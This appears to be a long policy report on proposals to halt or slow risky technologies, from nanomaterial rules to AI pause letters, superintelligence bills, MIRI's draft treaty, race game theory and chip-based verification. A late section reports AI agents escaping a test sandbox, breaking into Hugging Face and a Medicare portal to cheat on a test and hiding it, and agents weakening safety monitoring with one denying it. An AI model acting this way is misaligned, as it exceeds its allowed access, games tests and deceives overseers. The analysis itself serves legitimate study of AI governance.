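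The ETC Group could claim some success. In *Nanotech* (2004), it noted that governments in Europe and North America were beginning to admit their safety rules might be inadequate. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, in The New Atlantis, called particle safety the only nanotechnology issue on which a broad consensus was forming. Environmentalists wanted protection, and companies feared a public revolt like the one against genetically modified crops.

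### Slow rules and mixed evidence

Despite this agreement, governments acted slowly. The academies had asked for a research centre with £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years, but the British government did not set one up. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 without specific rules for nanomaterials. Cosmetics companies have had to identify nanoscale ingredients on their labels since 2013. REACH did not explicitly require companies to supply safety information on the nanoscale forms of a chemical until January 2020, and a company that makes less than a tonne of the chemical a year does not have to register it. In the United States, a 2017 rule required companies to report once on the nanomaterials they produced and what they knew about the risks.

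The comparison of carbon nanotubes with asbestos turned out to be partly right. In 2008 researchers in Britain injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation like that from asbestos, but short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans but had too little evidence to classify the others. A single rule for all nanotubes would therefore be too strict for some types and perhaps too lenient for others.

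The evidence on titanium dioxide is still disputed. The EU banned it as a food colouring in 2022, after its food safety agency said it could no longer rule out that the additive damages DNA. British regulators disagreed and left it on sale. The EU had also classified some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. In August 2025 its highest court upheld a decision to annul that classification because the scientific assessment behind it had left out relevant factors.

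A European ban on several nanoscale cosmetic ingredients, including forms of copper, gold and platinum, applied to new products from February 2025 and to all sales from November. But in July 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the requirement that companies notify it before selling cosmetics that contain nanomaterials.

### What a halt would have delayed

The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 carry their genetic instructions in lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat about 100 nanometres across. Without this protection the mRNA would break down before it reached a cell. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

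Whether a moratorium would have delayed the mRNA vaccines depends on its terms. The ETC Group's 2002 proposal covered only commercial production, so scientists could have kept developing the lipid particles used in the vaccines. The 2003 version also covered laboratories. If it had included lipid particles and lasted until REACH had explicit rules for nanomaterials, it would have ended in January 2020, the month Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. Researchers would then have had to start work on the particles during the pandemic. Governments might have written the rules sooner if an industry had been waiting for them, and they might have exempted medicines, which already had to pass safety trials.

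The harm a halt on materials might have prevented is harder to measure. Nanomaterials have been widely sold for more than 20 years, and nobody has traced a disaster on the scale of asbestos to them. This is encouraging, but asbestos cancers often appear 20 to 50 years after exposure, so workers who inhaled nanotubes in the 2000s could still become ill.

There is even less evidence about molecular manufacturing. Governments didn't forbid it and grey goo never appeared, but nobody built the machines that might have produced it, so its absence doesn't show that refusing a moratorium was safe. The narrow moratorium Freitas wanted would probably have delayed nothing of value so far, since no laboratory has been close to building a machine that could forage for materials and copy itself.

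## AI: proposals to ban, pause or slow it

Frontier AI is already on sale, unlike self-copying nanomachines, and some of the people developing it have said that it could end in catastrophe. Since 2023, campaigners, legislators and staff at AI companies have proposed ways to stop or slow its development.

### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the letter's main demands. Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among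 the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did.

No laboratory is known to have paused because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and in July Musk launched an AI company, xAI. OpenAI had not yet begun training GPT-5, so it could have complied with the letter for a while without changing its plans. The letter may have helped persuade governments to meet at Bletchley Park that November, though ChatGPT's popularity had already given them reason to worry.

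A six-month pause was long enough for a company to lose ground to its rivals but probably too short for anyone to write and test safety standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. The letter also gave no company a reason to stop before its rivals, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem three years later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, but a promise like this doesn't commit a company to anything until someone arranges for the others to join.

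In October 2025 the same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The 2023 letter would have stopped the next model, whereas the 2025 statement would let companies keep releasing better models that fell short of superintelligence. That probably made the statement easier to sign, but it didn't specify how to recognise when development should stop.

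### A draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It is a detailed draft agreement for a worldwide halt, to be led by the United States and China. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from any other industry, and that nobody yet knows how to give human goals to an AI much more intelligent than people.

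The agreement would sort training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. Developers could use no more than 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further.

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could legally train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, and guessing too high could be fatal.

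Better training methods would gradually weaken these limits, as they would the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could match a model at the 10²⁴ limit with 10²² calculations, and would not have to tell anyone. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing. If governments kept lowering the limit to compensate, they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

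Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. They would forbid or supervise work on subjects such as more efficient AI chips, ways to train a model across many scattered computers, and general methods that make models much more capable. Work on medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars could continue. This is Joy's relinquishment applied to part of one field, and they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It also makes the halt broader than it first appears, because a better chip speeds up weather forecasts as well as AI, and a scientist cannot always know in advance whether a new training method will be useful only for medicine.

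A country suspected of breaking the rules would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the suspicion proved correct, the others could demand extra monitoring, restrict trade or deny visas. As a last resort, they could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to bystanders and stop once the forbidden work stopped. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

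The threat of force might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against a state with nuclear weapons, because a strike on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe that the agreement is meant to prevent. The council also decides unanimously, so it would be of little help if the United States or China cheated. MIRI answers that countries frightened of superintelligence might attack each other anyway, and that agreed rules would give them other options first.

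Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap may now be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best models sold to the public.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like their draft. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids and other essential services, and then advance notice of large training runs.

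### The American and British bills

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI work. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, issued on 3 September 2026, a company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it. A new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, and the United States would have to seek agreements to prevent anyone else from building one.

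Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti that the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". President Donald Trump opposes such limits. The day before the bill's launch, he told the United Nations that whichever country wins the race to superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

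Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a British bill on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a worldwide treaty (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but was considering narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill was always unlikely to pass, since Parliament gives bills from individual members so little time that they very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

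ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, drafted the British bill. Under a version from earlier in 2026, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who tried to build superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

### Would the bans cover models already on sale?

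In the September summary of the American bill, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. But most people who use the word mean something far beyond human ability.

Read literally, this definition might well have covered products already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI as capable as a person. Brockman had a commercial interest in saying so, but a court could find that Astra met the definition without accepting his whole claim, because the definition requires only a broad range of tasks, not all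 of them. OpenAI could point to things that most people do better than Astra, while prosecutors could point to translation, programming and mathematics. It is also unclear from the summary whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. As early as 2023, the signatories of the pause letter had described AI systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

If the definition covered Astra, the bill would have required the government to supervise the destruction of a model that people were already using. The sponsors apparently didn't intend this, since Casar said he did not want to pause all AI and hoped for medical breakthroughs.

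By the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September, news reports described a system that "exceeds" human cognition instead of one that matches it. This is an improvement, but it may not settle whether the bill would ban existing models. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Existing models can certainly produce deceptive statements, and whether they would be illegal depends on how strictly a regulator interpreted the list.

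ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by power rather than intelligence, as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. No model on sale plausibly fits that description. ControlAI's separate *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* similarly refers to systems that can escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

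A definition based on power has a different weakness, because nobody can confirm that a system is able to defeat an army until somebody has built it, and by then it is too late. ControlAI therefore restricts earlier steps as well. Its draft lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Trying to make a model materially better at any of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A company that taught its model to find software flaws so that hospitals could repair them might be committing a crime. The draft would leave existing models legal but prohibit many improvements to them.

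The draft also forbids AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves, unless a person has approved the aims and methods before each important stage. A company might comply by having an engineer sign the approvals without reading them.

A compute threshold is clear enough to avoid most of these arguments, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Legislators could instead describe the dangers they fear, but the description would be vague. It seems sensible to use the threshold to decide which models to examine, and the results to decide which to forbid.

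### A moratorium on the whole frontier

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They also asked investors to stop financing frontier AI. These demands go much further than a ban on superintelligence. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text.

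Unlike MIRI, the signatories would take existing products off the market. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm", which could include most leading chatbots. The signatories work on issues such as labour rights, racial justice and the environment. Besides extinction, they cite fraud, surveillance, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth.

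These harms are serious, but they are poor reasons to halt frontier models. A halt would leave fraudsters with older, cheaper models that can already write a convincing email, and it would take the newest models away from everyone who uses them harmlessly. Specific laws on fraud, surveillance and employment would address these harms more directly. The danger of losing control of AI is a much better reason to limit the most capable systems, because that danger is likely to grow as they improve.

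### Slowing down instead

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

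The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing AI down, in case that became necessary. They were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

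The request doesn't require any company to slow down before its rivals. But it leaves the hardest decision, when to use the tools, for later. The companies' earlier promises are not an encouraging precedent. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay work if their models became more dangerous than their safeguards could handle. Several outside experts told Fortune that an OpenAI security breach in July might have crossed the company's own threshold for pausing, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. A company that judges its own compliance has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't reached the limit.

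Others have sought a slowdown without waiting for federal action. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws asked AI laboratories to agree on a joint framework for pacing their work.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a 2025 scenario in which AI development ends in disaster, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Its plan calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States, China and other major powers. Companies in several countries would keep making their models more capable, but gradually. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, wants the change to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. The companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it.

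MIRI and the AI Futures Project both fear superintelligence, but they disagree about how people could learn to control it. Gradual development is safer than a long halt followed by a sudden resumption if researchers can study each slightly stronger model and correct its faults before building the next. Scher and colleagues believe instead that the worst faults appear only in systems already too powerful to correct, so gradual development would lead to the same disaster later. Nobody has evidence from a superintelligent system, so both views depend on how reliably the behaviour of weaker models predicts that of stronger ones.

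On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

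OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* words and the model gave the *i*th word a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The score is attractive because anybody with access to the model can calculate it with little computation, and because it has tended to improve along with general ability.

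Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. A developer might, for example, make a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text without harming its ability to write software. Kaplan also thought the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

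Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found that even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next word, though those models were clearly not superintelligent. Kaplan's objections apply more to perplexity as a measure than to the idea of agreed limits. A limit based on several tests, some of them secret, would be harder to game but also harder for rival companies to agree on.

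### What would end each restriction

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and some research | A record of success in making AI safe, among other conditions |
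| Sanders–Casar ban, 2026 | Superintelligence and its precursors | Nothing |
| Sanders–Casar pause, 2026 | Developing the most advanced AI | Safety rules from a new department |
| ControlAI's draft bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and steps towards it | Nothing |
| Civil-society call, 2026 | Developing, financing and selling frontier AI | Five conditions on oversight and law |
| AI Futures Project's plan | Rapid progress towards superintelligence | Gradual development until about 2040 |
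| OpenAI's suggestion, 2026 | Passing an agreed limit on ability | Proof of adequate safeguards, one limit at a time |

Only the two bills contain a ban in the strict sense, and a later parliament could repeal either. The 2025 statement uses the word "prohibition" but sets conditions for lifting it, so the proposal is a moratorium.

Some of these conditions depend mainly on political effort. A government could set up a department and write rules within a few years, so the Sanders–Casar pause might be fairly short. The five civil-society conditions include independent certification, disclosure of spending on safety, criminal liability for executives and strict controls in sectors such as health. Legislators could meet most of them, but would have to do so in every important country.

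Scientific conditions are harder to satisfy. MIRI wants a research field with years of success at controlling AI, an established consensus about the methods, and strong protection against misuse, and accepts that this may take decades. But Scher and colleagues think the hardest problems will appear only in very capable systems, which the agreement would forbid anyone to build. Researchers might therefore solve every problem they could study and still not know whether their methods would work on superintelligence. The draft partly addresses this by proposing a single, internationally monitored project that would eventually proceed with great care. The 2025 statement leaves the question open. The dispute over editing embryos showed that a demand for consensus is hard to apply when nobody has defined what counts as consensus.

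### What AI systems have done so far

The July breach began when OpenAI tested two models on a set of computer-security problems. According to Nolan, the models escaped their closed environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. More than 1,000 copies of the models took part, and they tried to hide the cheating. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

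Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 examples of misbehaviour by its agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In June, one agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News reported in October that two other agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

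None of these incidents came close to catastrophe, and there is no sign that the Hugging Face models pursued anything except a better score. But a system can be dangerous without seeking power. The models broke the law to complete an ordinary task, and their developer was slow to notice. The published cases can't show how often this happens, because they include only what OpenAI detected and chose to disclose.

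The most useful independent assessment comes from METR, a group that tests AI systems. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

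If METR is right, there is little reason to withdraw today's models on these grounds but much better reason to limit how quickly companies replace them, because the protection that now matters most will weaken as models improve.

The evidence on biological weapons is reassuring but dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

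With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and beginners may be less of a concern than trained biologists, who might get more out of the same advice. Still, the trial is a better guide than a written exam, on which models can score well without helping anyone keep cells alive. Sanders's office points out that AI has been used to create new viruses. In the best-known case, in 2025, scientists in California used a specialised model to design viruses that infect bacteria, and they needed an expert laboratory to make the viruses.

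### The critics' reply

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on the methods behind modern AI, is the most prominent scientific critic of these proposals. In April 2023 he and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued against the six-month pause. LeCun said he would accept regulation of products but not of research, because he thought research would make AI safer.

He has often compared fears of superintelligence with worrying about jet aircraft before anyone invented the jet engine. In a post on X in May 2024, he wrote that researchers first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry "hundreds of passengers at near the speed of sound over the oceans". Nobody could have made such aircraft safe then, because nobody knew how they would work. A ban on jet engines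 in the 1920s would have protected no one for years and, if it had lasted, would have prevented modern air travel.

Part of this argument is out of date. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics and broken into companies' computers, so there is now a good deal to study and regulate. LeCun can answer that language models still lack a cat's understanding of the physical world, and he has founded a company to pursue a different approach. If he is right that language models will never lead to superintelligence, a ban on training larger ones would give up their benefits without preventing it. MIRI's draft would be even worse from his point of view, because its limits on research could eventually extend to other approaches that seemed likely to succeed.

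The comparison also depends on engineers being able to learn from failure. In 1954 two Comets, an early type of jet airliner, broke up in flight and killed everyone on board. Investigators recovered wreckage and found that the metal had weakened around openings in the cabin, and later aircraft were safer. This is what Wildavsky called resilience, and it worked because each crash killed dozens of people rather than all of humanity. Most AI failures will probably be limited in this way too, but supporters of a ban worry about one that would kill everyone.

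Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, distrusts the AI companies more than the technology. In its *Statement* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, responded to calls for a pause that the heads of several AI companies had made during one week in September. She accepted that they were building something dangerous but wanted strict regulation that also held them responsible for harm they had already done. A pause designed by the leading companies could preserve their lead and distract from that harm. This is a good reason for governments to set the terms but a weak reason to reject a pause, because a limit can serve a company's interest and still protect the public.

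Another common objection is that a pause in training might lead to a dangerous jump in computing when it ends. If manufacturers kept making chips and the computing available for a single training run doubled every year, the first model trained after a three-year pause could use eight times as much computing as the last one before it. Developers would then skip the intermediate models from which they might have learned. This is a serious problem for a short pause with a fixed end date, but less so for the AI Futures Project's plan, which has developers increase their models' ability gradually, or for a treaty that raises its compute threshold in small steps when the halt ends.

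## Whether a worldwide ban could be verified and enforced

A worldwide halt would depend on governments keeping a promise that they might gain by breaking. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a government would have good reason to keep that promise.

### A game for two states

Suppose two equally advanced states can each halt work on superintelligence or build it. The numbers in this example are invented. If only one state builds and there is no disaster, it comes to dominate the other, scoring +10 while its rival scores −10. If both build and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning, so each scores 0 on average. If both halt, each scores 0. The chance of a disaster that ruins both states is 10 per cent if one builds and 15 per cent if both do.

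Let L be the loss each state would suffer in a disaster. A state that builds alone can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1L, and a state that halts while the other builds can expect −0.9 × 10 − 0.1L. If both build, each can expect −0.15L. These are a state's scores for two values of L:

| Own choice | L = 50, rival halts | L = 50, rival builds | L = 120, rival halts | L = 120, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
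| Halt | 0 | −14 | 0 | −21 |
| Build | +4 | −7.5 | −3 | −18 |

If the loss is 50, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and score −7.5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the loss is 120, a state does best to halt as long as its rival halts too. If the rival builds, the state does better to build as well, because the rival has already created most of the danger and halting would only add defeat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Whether both states halt or both build, neither gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, the trust dilemma covers losses between 90 and 180. Above 180, a state should halt even if its rival builds.

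In a trust dilemma, each state has to judge how likely the other is to cheat. At a loss of 120, halting is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to halt, but at a loss of 100 the rival must be more than 80 per cent likely to halt. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational for the two countries only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained.

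Inspection can provide that confidence, and it can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating starts building too, so that both score −7.5. At a loss of 50, cheating gains 4 if it goes undetected and loses 7.5 if it is detected. A 35 per cent chance of detection is then enough to make cheating a loss on average, provided the other state finds out in time to respond.

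*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model in which one state may be ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a race is most likely when the two states are almost level, since cutting a few corners could then decide the winner. When the gap is wider, the leader may want to pause while the state behind wants to keep going and overtake it. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint halt easier, as does doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

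American and Chinese AI systems are now only months apart, which is close to the worst case in this model. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing because experts and the public are more worried about losing control of AI. They offer less evidence about the few leaders who would have to sign one. Trump, for example, has told the United Nations that whoever wins the race "wins".

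States have much less reason to cheat on a ban on mirror bacteria. In the invented game, if the prize for building is zero, halting is the better choice whatever the rival does and however large the loss. But the game covers only governments that want to survive, and a terrorist who wanted a catastrophe would have quite different payoffs.

### Three treaties and how countries broke them

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then built a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed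 tainted meat, and American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

Inspectors might have found it sooner, but Iraq's example suggests that the work would have been slow. UN inspectors had unusually wide powers in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and it still took them until 1995 to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used.

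By July 2023, inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that a member had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. They have done less well with weapons that governments hide. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No country has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

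Nuclear safeguards depend on measuring a scarce material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors check that no such quantity has gone missing from a country's declared sites. Before 1991 they rarely visited other sites, and they missed Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium. Governments responded by agreeing on an additional protocol that gives the agency wider access in countries that accept it.

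Inspectors caught North Korea in 1992, when their samples showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. But other governments could not agree on a response that worked, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

A treaty on AI or biology would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses. Inspectors are good at checking what a government declares and much worse at finding what it hides. Even when they find a violation, the offender may continue if it is willing to bear the consequences. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, so an imperfect system can greatly slow the spread of a dangerous technology.

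### What an inspector could look for

Inspectors would have almost no way to detect molecular manufacturing. Nobody has built the machines, so nobody knows which materials, tools or waste would reveal them. Many university laboratories already have instruments that can move single atoms, and the design work needs only a computer. Governments could agree to forbid self-copying machines, but for now they could check little beyond what scientists publish.

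Biology is easier to inspect, but it lacks the features that make nuclear safeguards work. A few bacteria can multiply into kilograms within days, so inspectors can't verify compliance by weighing the stock. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A laboratory doing forbidden work can fit inside an ordinary building.

An attempt to make the first mirror bacterium might be easier to detect than work on an ordinary germ weapon. Its makers would need large amounts of mirror-image building blocks, and few laboratories buy these in quantity, so inspectors could track those purchases. This method would stop working once somebody had a living cell, because the cell could make its own mirror molecules from simple nutrients.

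Of the three technologies, AI gives inspectors the most to check. A UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI gives two reasons: officials can measure computing power, and only a few companies have much of it. The largest data centres also use as much electricity as a town, and their cooling equipment is visible from space.

### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement. It divides the work into tracking new chips, controlling what known chips do, and finding hidden chips.

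New chips are the easiest to control. The industry depends on three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for the fast memory that AI chips need, as well as on the Taiwanese chipmaker and the Dutch machine builder in Miotti's argument. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, and as a last resort governments could stop production altogether.

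Inspectors could monitor an approved data centre with cameras, power meters and network sensors. They could also repeat part of a declared job and check whether the results matched. *Article VII*, a commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, suggests connecting the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow cables could run a finished model but could not easily train a new one. This works with the training methods of 2025. A method that needed less communication would make the slow cables ineffective, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on training across scattered computers.

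Hidden chips are the main difficulty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could match 15.7 million of them to an owner from public sources, but it had located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can help if the chips are together. A computer program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. The times in this table assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum:

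| Hidden H100 chips | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ calculations | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site using about 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 9½ months | 79 years |

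MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations is therefore far too low to enforce by satellite, since someone with a single container of chips could exceed it in less than a year. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce because breaking it within a year would take about 8,000 chips, close to the smallest installation that satellites can recognise. But a higher limit is more likely to permit a dangerous system. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set absolute limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

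A determined government could hide more than this. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out disguised secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also say that their figure for what satellites can detect rests on one public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### Why the limits wear away

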